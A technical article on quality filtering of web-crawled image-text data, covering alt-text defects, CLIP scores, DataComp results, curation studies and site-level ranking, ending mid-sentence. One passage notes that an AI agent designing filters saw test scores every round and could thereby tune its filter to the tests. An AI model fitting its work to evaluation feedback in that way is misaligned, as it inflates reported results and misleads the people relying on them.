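# Automatic quality filtering of web-crawled data for multimodal models

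## What web-crawled multimodal data contains and what a filter does

Multimodal models are machine-learning models that handle more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Some match pictures to descriptions, some draw a picture from a written prompt, and vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. Training any of them takes a very large number of images paired with related text, and the cheapest source is the public web. But people post images and text online for their own purposes, such as selling shoes or previewing a football match, and have little reason to care whether the words describe the picture. Quality filtering is therefore done after crawling the web and before training the model, using software to keep the items that seem worth learning from.

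Most open training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The organisation behind it has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. The August 2026 snapshot, gathered in two weeks, contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts and takes up 360 TiB uncompressed (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

### From a web page to a training example

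In a page's HTML source, an image is a tag that holds the address of the picture file and sometimes an alt-text, which replaces the picture when a browser cannot show it or when a blind visitor uses a screen reader. An image-text pair is the picture plus the text attached to it, usually the alt-text. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) collected 5.85 billion pairs for *LAION-5B*. They parsed the image tags out of Common Crawl's metadata files, kept those with alt-text, and ran a language detector on the text. The metadata holds only links, so they then downloaded each picture from its original address. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data, then scored how well each remaining image matched its text and discarded the low scorers. That last step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

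Much web-crawled data is lost or removed before quality filtering begins. In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) collected about 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and alt-text from every Common Crawl snapshot from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of these and got 16.8 billion. Removing unsafe material left 13.6 billion, and removing near-copies of the images in their test sets left 13.1 billion. They randomly sampled 12.8 billion of the remaining pairs and released them for other researchers to filter. A collection like this, downloaded but not yet filtered for quality, is called a candidate pool.

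Even correctly written alt-text makes an awkward caption. WHATWG's *Living Standard* (2025), the HTML specification, defines alt-text as a replacement for the image, not a description of it. For a picture in a text adventure, "The house is white, with a boarded front door." is correct because it continues the surrounding prose, while "A white house, with a boarded front door." is a mistake. The second version would be at least as useful for training a model. Under the same rules, a decorative picture should have empty alt-text, however much it shows.

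Many images on the web have missing, empty or poor alt-text. In its 2025 *Web Almanac*, HTTP Archive found that 13–14% of images had no alt attribute and another 30% had an empty one. About 8.5% of alt-texts ended in a file extension such as .jpg, typically because a publishing tool had inserted the file name. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group that scans the home pages of a million leading sites every year, classed 13.4% of alt-texts as questionable or repetitive. Wissiak's *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* gives 10.8% for the 2026 scan. Home pages of leading sites are presumably better kept than the rest of the web, so the two WebAIM figures are more likely too low than too high for a full crawl.

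Image-text pairs also lose the rest of the page. An interleaved document keeps the page's text and images in their original order. *OBELICS* (2023), which introduced an open dataset of 141 million such documents with 353 million images, shows one page extracted both ways. The page previews a match between Tottenham and Chelsea. In the pairs, the pictures come only with alt-texts like "Tottenham vs Chelsea Live Streaming", while the interleaved document includes paragraphs on the kick-off time, the stadium and the record of the teams' 54 earlier meetings.

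The richer format takes more work to process, because the software has to separate the article from the menus, adverts and share buttons around it. The text is also less closely related to the images. On a normal web page, a paragraph about past results can sit next to a photograph of a stadium without describing anything in it, so a test designed for pairs, which checks whether the text describes the image, can't be used unchanged on documents.

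### How a model learns from pairs

CLIP, the model that made such pairs valuable, is also the basis of many of the filters. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs. It has two parts: an image encoder $f$, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder $g$, which turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders until matching images and texts get similar vectors. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

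$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(t)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(t)\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text embeddings can range from −1 to 1, but it can't be read as a percentage. Schuhmann and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.28 for English pairs.

The training is "contrastive" because the model learns from comparisons. At each step it receives a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, $N^2$ numbers in all. Training then raises the $N$ similarities that belong to real pairs and lowers the other $N^2-N$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which comes to more than a billion comparisons per step. For image $i$ the quantity to minimise is

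$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(I_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The expression is small when the image's own text scores well above all the other texts in the batch. A matching expression does the same for each text across all the images, and the loss is the average of the two.

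The only evidence that a text belongs to an image is that the two shared an HTML tag, and nothing in this procedure checks whether they match. If a photograph of a bicycle is paired with the text "IMG_2187.jpg", training moves the image's embedding towards that of the file name and away from those of every other text in the batch, including "red bicycle against a wall" if that text is present. Duplicate pairs are also a problem because, when two copies land in the same batch, the loss treats each copy's text as wrong for the other copy's image.

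A trained CLIP model can classify pictures with no further training by comparing each picture's vector with the vectors of the class names and picking the closest. The share it classifies correctly is its zero-shot accuracy. Many vision-language models also reuse CLIP's image encoder. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, uses the open model LLaVA as a simple example. In LLaVA, a CLIP encoder with fixed weights turns the image into vectors, and a small network called a projector maps them into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them like extra words in front of the user's question. The first stage of training fits only the projector, on images with captions. Flamingo, which Vo also covers, learns from interleaved documents, which mix images and text. Bad web data can therefore reach a vision-language model through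 the encoder it starts from and through its own training examples.

### What is wrong with the data

The most obvious defect, and a common one, is text unrelated to the image, such as a photo of a bicycle labelled "IMG_2187.jpg". Radford and colleagues examined a collection of 100 million photographs in which many "titles" were camera file names such as 20160716_113957.JPG. When they kept only images with a title or description in natural English, about 15 million remained.

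Boilerplate is text that a site repeats regardless of a page's topic. *MINT-1T* (2024), which describes a large interleaved dataset, gives "Skip to content" and "Blog Archive" as examples that survived a first round of duplicate removal. *WIT* (2021), which describes image-text data from Wikipedia, lists the equivalent for alt-texts, words like "icon" and "stub", among the phrases to remove.

Spam is harder to filter out because its words often relate to the picture. For example, a photograph of one shoe might have the alt-text "shoes buy shoes cheap shoes online sale". Schuhmann and colleagues noticed search-engine keywords and product tags in part of their data, and *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites earlier evidence of schemes that added poor alt-text in bulk to raise search rankings.

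Web-crawled data also contains duplicates, such as a manufacturer's product photo that hundreds of shops have copied. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) repeats an estimate by Webster and colleagues that LAION-5B contains 700 million duplicate images. That would be about 12% of the dataset. Some repeats are worth keeping, because an image that appears on a few pages tends to have different text around it each time. *OBELICS* therefore removed an image only if it appeared more than ten times.

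Some images contain only printed text. WHATWG gives the example of a decorated graphic that reads "Earth Day", for which the correct alt-text is "Earth Day". The text matches the image exactly, but a model can pair them by recognising letters, without learning what anything looks like. *T-MARS* (2023) describes an earlier remedy that removed every image containing text that shares five consecutive characters with its caption. Whether such images are a defect depends on the model's purpose, since a model that must answer questions about scanned documents needs many of them.

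Machine-made pages, such as a travel guide that a language model wrote, are the fastest-growing category. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. The estimate doesn't measure how many pages are bad, because it includes AI-edited text, and a human author may have used a chatbot only to tidy the grammar.

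The last kind, and the most awkward to filter, is well-written falsehood, such as a sharp photograph of a flooded street with a fluent caption that names the wrong city and year. The text matches the image, isn't stuffed with keywords, and may be the only copy, so filters that check these properties can keep the pair.

That example shows why it helps to distinguish low quality from unreliability. An item is of low quality if a model learns little from it, as with the file name or the hundredth copy of a logo. It is unreliable if it teaches or reports something false. Most automatic filters are designed to detect low quality. They measure how well words fit a picture, how fluent a text is or how often it recurs, and none of these measures depends on whether a claim is true. The flood photograph would probably pass all of these filters, quite possibly with higher scores than a snapshot with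 a true but clumsy caption.

The harm done by false or uninformative pages depends on how the crawl is used. In training, a model processes billions of items and each one shifts its weights slightly, so a single false page usually has little effect, but large numbers of uninformative pages waste computation. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches a few documents when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them, so a single false page can determine the answer. The operator can delete that page from the index the same day, which is not possible with a page that a model has already been trained on.

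### Scores, thresholds and repetition

A filter consists of a score $s$ and a threshold $\theta$. It gives each item $x$ a number $s(x)$ and keeps the item if $s(x)\ge\theta$. For a rule like "at least 5 KB", the score is the file size. The step that removed most of LAION-5B's candidates used the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between an image and its text. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the goal of that step as determining whether a text accurately describes its image. Under WHATWG's rules, however, a good alt-text need not describe its image.

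The score ranks the items, and the threshold determines how many the filter keeps. The share of the candidate pool that a filter keeps is its retention rate, which was about 12% for LAION-5B's CLIP step. A good score can still produce a poor dataset if the threshold is badly chosen.

All of this has to happen without manual labelling, because one person spending one second on each of DataComp's 12.8 billion pairs, without sleep, would need about 400 years. No one judges the crawled items one by one to teach or run the filter, but people still decide what counts as good, and the filter applies their choices billions of times. *LAION-400M* (2021), on the predecessor of LAION-5B, reports a similarity threshold of 0.3 that its makers chose by looking at examples. The *OBELICS* team trained a text classifier with curated collections such as Wikipedia as examples of good writing and random Common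 Crawl pages as examples of bad writing, so the classifier relied on the judgement of Wikipedia's editors without anyone labelling a crawled page. The same team also wrote a list of forbidden strings in image addresses, including "logo".

A threshold also determines how often a model meets each item it keeps. Developers usually fix the length of training in advance as a number of samples seen, which counts repetitions and, together with the size of the model, sets the computing cost. If $S$ is the number of samples seen, $P$ the size of the candidate pool and $\rho$ the retention rate, then

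$$\text{repetitions per item}=\frac{\text{samples seen}}{\text{items kept}}=\frac{S}{\rho P}$$

Gadre and colleagues give the example of a training budget of 12.8 billion samples. A filter that keeps 6.4 billion pairs leads to two passes over the data, and one that keeps 3.2 billion leads to four. Their best dataset has 1.4 billion pairs, so at that budget the model sees each pair about nine times. Ten times the budget would raise that to about ninety.

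## Testing a filter, and what noisy data costs the trained model

Researchers judge a filter by training a model, called the induced model, on the items the filter kept and then testing that model. They do this because a person inspecting the items can spot a bad caption such as "IMG_2187.jpg", but can't tell whether a model will learn more from 1.4 billion good pairs, seen nine times each, than from 12.8 billion mixed pairs seen once.

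Plausible ideas can fail this test badly. Gadre and colleagues ran an object detector over a pool of 128 million images and resampled the pool so that each of 1,203 kinds of object appeared equally often. A model trained on the resampled pool recognised 3.8% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, compared with 17.6% for a model trained on the original pool. They suggest that balancing hurt the model because it repeats the pairs with rare objects many times, so copies of a pair often land in the same batch and disturb the contrastive training.

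### What has to stay the same

A comparison of two filters is fair only if both start from the same candidate pool, since a filter with a larger pool can be stricter and still keep as many pairs. The models trained on the filtered data must also have the same architecture and see the same number of samples. The filtered datasets can differ in size, because choosing how much to keep is part of filtering. If researchers fixed the number of passes over the data instead of the number of samples seen, they would credit a lenient filter with gains that came from training longer on its larger dataset.

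Training settings can account for much of the apparent difference between two datasets, even when the architecture and number of samples seen are the same. Gadre and colleagues report results for two models trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, with the same architecture and about 13 billion samples seen. An earlier group's model reached 73.1% on ImageNet, while the one trained with Gadre and colleagues' settings reached 75.7%. They report that their best dataset beats LAION-2B by 6.1 percentage points, but this is its lead over the earlier group's model. Its lead over their own LAION-2B model is 3.5 points, so around 40% of the reported gain seems to come from training settings rather than data.

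### How DataComp works

DataComp, the benchmark that Gadre and colleagues released in 2023, fixes the data pool, the model and the number of training samples seen at each of four scales. The smallest pool has 12.8 million pairs, and each later pool is ten times as large as the one before, up to 12.8 billion. The number of samples seen always equals the size of the pool, so a model trained on the whole pool makes one pass over it. The model ranges from a small image encoder (ViT-B/32) at the two lower scales to one the size of OpenAI's best-known CLIP model (ViT-L/14) at the largest. One training run takes 4 hours on a single A100 graphics processor at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 of them at the largest.

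Participants submit a list of the pairs they want to keep, and may list a pair several times to give it more weight. They may not change anything about the training or run any code on the test images, but they may use the names of the test categories and the training images that come with the test tasks.

The trained model is then tested on 38 tasks without further training. In 35 of them it classifies images, including satellite pictures, traffic signs and tissue samples that may contain cancer. In the other three it matches images with texts. Most tasks are scored by accuracy, and the overall result is the plain average of the 38 scores, between 0 and 1. On five of the tasks, such as counting objects in computer-drawn scenes, every model did about as well as random guessing, regardless of its training data. Including these five makes the differences between the models' averages smaller,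 but Gadre and colleagues found much the same pattern of results without them.

### The measured cost of noise

The baselines at the largest scale show most clearly how much worse a CLIP model performs when trained on unfiltered web data. In the table, "CLIP score" means keeping the 30% of pairs whose image and text match best according to an existing CLIP model. "LAION-style" means keeping English pairs that score above LAION's cut-off of 0.28. The number of passes is 12.8 billion samples divided by the number of pairs kept.

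| Filter | Pairs kept | Share of pool | Passes | ImageNet | Image-text matching | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 100% | 1.0 | 72.3% | 0.569 | 0.621 |
| LAION-style | 1.3 billion | 10% | 9.8 | 75.5% | 0.620 | 0.636 |
| CLIP score | 3.84 billion | 30% | 3.3 | 76.4% | 0.588 | 0.650 |
| CLIP score and image filter | 1.38 billion | 11% | 9.3 | 79.2% | 0.608 | 0.663 |

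Compared with no filtering, the best filter reduces the model's error rate on ImageNet from 27.7% to 20.8%, a quarter fewer mistakes for the same training compute. An earlier, larger model trained on LAION-2B used nine times the compute and had an error rate of 21.5% (78.5% accuracy).

The LAION-style filter and the best filter keep almost the same number of pairs, so their models see each pair almost equally often. The models still differ by 3.7 points on ImageNet and 0.027 on average. This gap must come from which pairs each filter kept, since dataset size and repetition can't explain it.

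Some of the improvement comes from removing data that isn't noise. At the 1.28-billion scale, removing only the pairs whose text isn't in English raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 50.0%. A correct Polish caption isn't noise, but the tests use English category names, so a model with a fixed training budget does better on them if it trains on English text. Filtering by CLIP score has a similar effect, since Gadre and colleagues found that higher-scoring pairs were more often in English. The table therefore measures how much worse a model does when its training data includes anything that doesn't help with these 38 tests, including mismatched and useless text.

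### Random subsets as a control

A filter changes which pairs the model trains on, and it makes the dataset smaller, so the model trains on each pair more often. To separate these effects, Gadre and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of the pool.

At the 1.28-billion scale, ImageNet accuracy was 45.9% with the full pool, 45.3% with a random half and 42.6% with a random tenth. It fell to 13.5% with a random hundredth, which meant a hundred passes over 12.8 million pairs. Repeating a smaller random sample never improved ImageNet accuracy at this scale, but moderate repetition did little harm, which is why strict filters are practical.

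The control is also a fairer baseline for filters than the full pool. The top tenth of the pool by CLIP score gave 52.8%, against 42.6% for a random tenth. Combining CLIP score with the image filter kept 11% of the pool and gave 63.1%, which is 17 points better than the full pool but about 20 points better than a random subset of nearly the same size. Comparing a filter with the full pool therefore understates the benefit of good selection, because training on less data itself lowers performance.

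How much accuracy a model loses when its dataset shrinks depends on how many different pairs are left, not only on the share the filter keeps. With a pool of 128 million pairs, training on a random tenth instead of the whole pool lowered ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 10.7%. At the 1.28-billion scale, the same reduction lowered it by only three points. Gadre and colleagues trained no models on random subsets of the 12.8-billion pool, but if the trend continues, discarding 90% of it at random would lower accuracy by less than three points.

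### Do small tests predict large ones?

A run at the largest scale takes about 40,000 processor hours, so most researchers have to develop their filters on small pools and hope that the ranking holds at larger scales. Gadre and colleagues checked this at three scales, not including the largest, using rank correlations, which are 1 when the filters rank in the same order at both scales and 0 when the orders are unrelated. For ImageNet accuracy, the correlation was 0.90 between the 12.8-million and 128-million scales, 0.85 between the 128-million and 1.28-billion scales, and 0.81 between the 12.8-million and 1.28-billion scales. For the average of all 38 tests, the corresponding figures were 0.85, 0.88 and 0.71.

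These correlations are high, but the best filter at a small scale may not be the best at a larger one. CLIP score combined with the image filter came first at the two largest scales but fourth of the seven main baselines at the smallest, where it averaged 0.144 against 0.173 for CLIP score alone. At 128 million pairs, both averaged 0.328. A team that tested filters on the smallest pool and kept only the winner would have discarded the filter that did best at the largest scales. The combined filter probably did worse at the smallest scale because it left only 1.4 million different pairs to learn from. Small tests are therefore better for identifying bad kinds of filter than for deciding how strict a good one should be.

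Other changes to the training mostly had little effect on the order. Doubling the batch size at the 128-million scale gave a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. Replacing the image encoder with a convolutional network, an older design, gave 0.87. Training ten times as long changed the order more, because the best threshold depends on the amount of compute.

### Filters tuned to the test

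The image filter in the best baseline selects web images that resemble those in ImageNet. It first discards pairs with very short or non-English text. It then converts the remaining images into CLIP vectors and groups them into 100,000 clusters of similar images. It finds the cluster nearest to each ImageNet training image and keeps only the web images in those clusters, so it discards even sharp, well-captioned photographs if they are unlike anything in ImageNet.

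DataComp's rules allow this because the filter doesn't use the test photographs. But the headline score is accuracy on ImageNet, so the filter selects data that resemble the test. At the 1.28-billion scale, the image filter alone was nearly equal to CLIP score alone on ImageNet, with 57.2% against 57.8%. Averaged over all 38 tests, however, the image filter scored about 0.48 and CLIP score 0.529.

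The average is also weighted toward ImageNet, because nine of the 38 tests are ImageNet, variants of it, or sets of photographs labelled with its categories. It also seems noisy. At the largest scale, adding the image filter to CLIP score raised the average by 0.013, but so did keeping the top 30% by CLIP score instead of the top 25%, which is a much smaller change. The image filter's gain of 2.8 points on ImageNet is more convincing, because those two thresholds differ by only 0.4 points there. The image filter clearly helps with ImageNet and probably helps a little elsewhere.

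The filters rank differently on image-text matching, where the model must find the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. At the largest scale, the scores were 0.620 for the LAION-style filter, 0.608 for the overall winner and 0.588 for CLIP score alone. The first two may have done better because they have an explicit English rule, which CLIP score alone lacks, and the tests use English sentences. For a model meant for image search, the LAION-style filter might have been the better choice, even though it was the weakest of the three on ImageNet.

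### Later results and a shrinking pool

Newer filters have beaten the 2023 baselines. At the largest scale, filtering networks (models trained to decide which pairs to keep) have passed 79.2% on ImageNet. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the smallest scale, a filter designed by an AI agent beat CLIP score, with an average of 0.166 compared with 0.147.

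The filter that scored 0.147 had scored 0.173 in 2023, which would have beaten the agent's 0.166. The pool has changed since then. DataComp distributes image addresses, not images, and many of the addresses no longer work. Kang and colleagues could download only 8.77 million of the smallest pool's 12.8 million pairs. The experiments in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) used 11.49 million.

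The missing pairs hurt the filter more than the unfiltered baseline. Training on everything still scored 0.134, almost the same as in 2023, but the advantage of CLIP-score filtering fell from 0.041 to 0.013. The top 30% of the shrunken pool is about 2.6 million pairs, roughly the same number as the top 20% of the full pool, which scored 0.151 in 2023, so the shortage of pairs probably explains most of the drop. A new filter can therefore be compared only with older filters rerun on the same surviving images.

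### Vision-language models that write text

All of these results are for CLIP models, which can't generate text. It is less certain that the same gains carry over to vision-language models that can, because there are far fewer controlled experiments on them.

Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *20/20 Vision Language Models*. They work at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in a large effect. As in DataComp, they changed only the data. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture, settings and compute, using 25 billion tokens for each model. One model in each pair was trained on about 10 million examples from MAmmoTH-VL, an open collection of images with questions and answers. The other was trained on a version the company had curated. They removed from both versions any training examples that overlapped with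 the tests.

For models with about 2 billion parameters, curation raised the average score on 20 public tests from 53.8% to 65.5%. The gains were 13.0 points at 1 billion parameters and 14.0 at 4 billion. The smallest model trained on curated data scored 61.9%, compared with 54.7% for the largest model trained without it.

These figures are weak evidence about filtering, though, because it was one of four steps. Joshi and colleagues also removed duplicates, changed the proportions of different kinds of data and added synthetic examples, some of them made for particular skills. They report results for the whole process but not for filtering alone. They also started from MAmmoTH-VL, a selection of instruction data in which other models had already rewritten many of the answers, rather than from a raw web crawl. It should therefore contain much less of the mismatched alt-text that filters for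 crawled pairs remove.

The gains are also very uneven. The formats of eleven of the 20 tests influenced the curation, and the average score on these eleven rose by 15.4 points. Four of them are "grounding" tests, in which the model must locate what a phrase describes, and without these four the rise was 4.8 points. The baseline models were erratic at grounding. On one grounding test, the 2-billion-parameter baseline scored 44.3%, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points between training runs, and the 4-billion-parameter baseline scored only 33.2%.

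The average score on the nine tests not used to design the curation rose by 7.2 points, and all nine scores improved. This is better evidence that the effect is general. But three tests of spatial reasoning, such as judging which object is closer, account for almost four fifths of this gain. Scores on the other six rose by 2.3 points on average.

The 13 of the 20 tests that don't cover grounding or spatial skills improved by 3.6 points on average. When Joshi and colleagues raised the models' context length (the amount of text and image data a model handles at once) from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the gain on those 13 tests shrank to 0.9 points. The average gain over all 20 stayed at almost 12 points because the grounding gains had grown. Gains so concentrated in two skills look more like the effect of new examples or a better mixture than of removing bad data, although only a run with the filtering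 step alone could confirm that. The study is good evidence that training data matters a great deal for these models, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from filtering.

### Letting AI agents design the filter

A test like DataComp turns filter design into a search for a higher score, so software can do the searching. Kang and colleagues built Curation-Bench to test how well AI agents do this. An agent here is a language model that can read files, write programs and run commands. It inspects a pool of data, then writes a program to select a subset and submits the result. A fixed process trains a model on that subset, tests it and returns the scores. The agent then tries again, usually for ten rounds.

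In the DataComp experiment, the agent was Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model. Its result of 0.166 is impressive compared with the two other published selection methods that Kang and colleagues tried. Neither did better than training on the whole pool, whether it kept 70%, 50% or 30%.

However, the agent had the advantage of seeing the test scores after every round, and the reported result is the best round of each session. Luck alone can't account for its lead of 0.019 over CLIP score, because repeated runs of the same filter varied by about 0.003, and the luckiest of ten such runs would typically score only about 0.005 too high. But ten rounds of feedback also let an agent adapt its filter to the particular tests. DataComp's rules forbid participants to examine a model's predictions on the test images, and the scores summarize some of the same information. The experiment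 had no separate set of tests to show how much of the lead would remain. Kang and colleagues themselves recommend such held-out tests for any dataset that an agent has put together.

Most of the experiments concerned vision-language models. The agents had to choose 10,000 of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA's instruction data, and the score was the trained model's average over eight tests. The model scored 28.8 before this training, 31.9 with random examples and 37.1 with the full set. Claude Code averaged 33.7, and three other agents scored between 32.8 and 33.3. The best published selection method in the comparison scored 33.6, so the strongest agent matched human-designed methods without clearly beating them.

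The model made one pass over whatever data it received, so the full set gave it about 66 times as much training as a subset of 10,000 examples. The experiment therefore shows which small samples are most useful. It doesn't show whether the other 655,000 examples do any harm, so its results don't measure the harm from noise in the way DataComp's do.

The agents programmed reliably but didn't explore much. Kang and colleagues labelled each round using Opus 4.7, the same model that Claude Code ran on. By those labels, only 27% of Claude Code's rounds tried a new kind of selection. In the rest it mostly adjusted its existing selection, for example by taking a few hundred more examples from one source and fewer from another. Giving it a list of possible strategies or a set of research papers made it try more kinds of selection but didn't raise its best score.

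Instructing the agent to choose, adapt and implement a published method in every round did raise the share of rounds with a new kind of selection, to 67%. The best of three sessions reached a score of 34.9. Its filter picked the examples on which the model made the largest errors, since the model could learn the most from them, and then dropped the most extreme, which were likely to be incoherent. With 10,000 examples it beat two published methods that had used 100,000 and scored 34.5 and 34.1. But the three sessions averaged 34.0 and the worst reached only 32.6, so on average the instruction improved little on letting the agent work freely. A stricter rule, which required the agent to justify each change with evidence from earlier rounds, improved its notes but lowered its average score to 32.9.

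## Judging whole websites before judging their pages

Filtering by website is cheap because there are far fewer sites than pages. Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot averages 53 pages per host, and software can apply a decision about a host to a list of web addresses before it downloads a single image. (A host is a full name such as en.wikipedia.org. A domain is the registered name, wikipedia.org, and can cover many hosts.)

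A site also provides evidence that no single image-text pair contains. A six-word alt-text is far too short for software to detect whether a machine wrote it, and the pair doesn't show who owns the site, which other sites link to it or whether its past articles were accurate.

How much a site reveals about any one page depends on how similar its pages are. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored 3 million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten text classifiers, most of them built to pick training data for language models. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between hosts:

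$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The share of variation in page scores explained by the host would be 1 if all pages of a host had the same score, and 0 if knowing the host didn't help predict a page's score. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 across the ten classifiers, so roughly half of the variation is between pages of the same site, which a site filter can't act on. The scores also cover only the text of the page. A shop with well-written product pages may still use file names as the alt-text of every photograph.

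### Published lists

A blocklist names sites to exclude, and checking an address against it takes almost no computation. People have already judged the sites. Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard rate news outlets, Wikipedia's editors list sources they consider unreliable, and security researchers report sites that steal passwords or spread malware.

*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang et al., 2025) merged eight such collections into labels for 662,575 domains, but few of the labels concern misinformation. About 650,000 come from collections of phishing sites and legitimate sites used for comparison, and only 4,818 come from misinformation lists. The two kinds of label aren't interchangeable. A classifier trained only on the misinformation lists was right about 47% of the time on the full mixture, no better than a coin toss.

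For news sites, Kondrup and colleagues used ratings of 11,520 domains, combined from six expert sources. Their monthly maps of the web contain 45 to 51 million domains, so at most about one in 4,000 has an expert rating. A blocklist keeps every site it doesn't list, including most new sites and most sites in languages the raters don't read. An allowlist, which keeps only approved sites, would discard nearly the whole web.

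Experts don't agree perfectly on how credible a website is. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. An automatic method that copied one of them exactly would still disagree with the other fairly often.

### Ranking sites by the links between them

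Links are available for almost every site, including those that no expert has rated. PageRank, the best-known ranking of this kind, imagines someone who clicks links at random and occasionally jumps to a random site. A site's score is the share of time this person spends there:

$$PR(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sites, the sum runs over the sites $u$ that link to $v$, and $L(u)$ is the number of sites that $u$ links to. The chance $d$ of following a link instead of jumping is usually 0.85. Harmonic centrality uses distances instead:

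$$H(v)=\sum_{u\neq v}\frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}(u,v)}$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(u,v)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from $u$ to $v$. A site from which no path leads to $v$ adds zero.

Suppose the web has three sites. An encyclopedia links only to a gossip site, the gossip site links only to the encyclopedia, and a village museum links only to the encyclopedia. Their PageRank scores are 0.49 for the encyclopedia, 0.46 for the gossip site and 0.05 for the museum. Their harmonic centrality scores, in the same order, are 2, 1.5 and 0. A single link from the encyclopedia lifts the gossip site almost to the top. The museum ranks last because no site links to it, regardless of how accurate its pages are.

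The only human judgement involved is that of the people who place links, and they may link to a site because it is useful, because it is outrageous or because its owner pays them. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of machine-written websites, found 32 near-identical sites that all linked into a network whose members pay for links to improve their search rankings.

Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality to decide which hosts to crawl and how deeply. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that can fetch only 10% of the available pages. When it visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality, it collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as it did in random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given every host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

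This result is weak partly because classifiers trained on English misjudge other languages. One of them gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English hosts. Its scores had a slight negative correlation with centrality across all hosts (−0.083). Among English hosts alone, the correlation was positive but still very weak (0.064).

Training experiments support this, though they covered only text models. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a text counterpart of DataComp, divided its pool into fifths by PageRank and trained models on them. No fifth did better than a random sample of the whole pool. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, also found no gain from a close relative of PageRank, but they did find a gain from betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. Taking half the training text from the most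 central hosts and half from the least central raised the average score over 23 tests from 39.8% to 41.4%. Since half of that text came from the least central hosts, the gain seems to come more from variety than from central sites being better.

Link data does a little better at predicting expert ratings. Kondrup and colleagues used link counts and similar features in a model that predicted ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions were off by 0.145 on average, compared with 0.167 for guessing the average rating for every site.

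### Averaging page scores over a site

If a classifier can score pages, the simplest score for a site is the mean over a sample of $m$ of them. How far such a mean can be trusted follows from the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{reliability}=\frac{m\,\mathrm{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}}$$

With an ICC of 0.5, reliability is 0.5 for one page, 0.75 for three and 0.94 for fifteen, so most of the benefit comes from the first few pages.

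Ostendorff's measurements show the same pattern, but with lower values. The share of high-quality pages in a three-page sample from a host correlated at 0.53 with the share among the host's remaining pages. The correlation rose to 0.57 with five pages and levelled off at 15 to 20 pages. These figures are modest partly because a three-page sample can give only four different shares.

Even so, three pages per host are enough to direct a crawler. In the simulation, sampling three pages per host and then fetching the rest from the best hosts yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per download as crawling every host to the same shallow depth, though the advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Crawling the most central hosts deeply made hardly any difference. How much of a host Common Crawl covers is almost unrelated to the host's quality (a correlation of −0.08 over 5.7 million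 hosts). Ostendorff estimates that each crawl misses tens of millions of good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already has, so no filter can select them.

A site's mean page score reflects every fault of the page classifier, including its language bias and the preferences of whoever chose its training examples. It also hides differences between pages on the same site. On a blogging platform, an average of 0.5 might mean that all the pages are mediocre, or that half are excellent and half are spam. In the second case, deleting the platform would lose the excellent pages. It is safer to use the site's score to decide where to look, as Ostendorff does, and to use a page filter to decide what to delete.

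None of this measures credibility, because Ostendorff compared the averages with other classifier scores, not with expert ratings.

### Checking a site's statements

Dong and colleagues proposed a more direct test in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). Software extracts simple statements from a site's pages, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and compares them with a knowledge base, a large database of facts. The site's score is roughly the share of its statements that are true.

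The difficulty is that the software may have misread the page. The method therefore estimates two probabilities for each extracted statement $i$: $c_i$, that the page really makes the statement, and $p_i$, that the statement is true. In simplified form the score is

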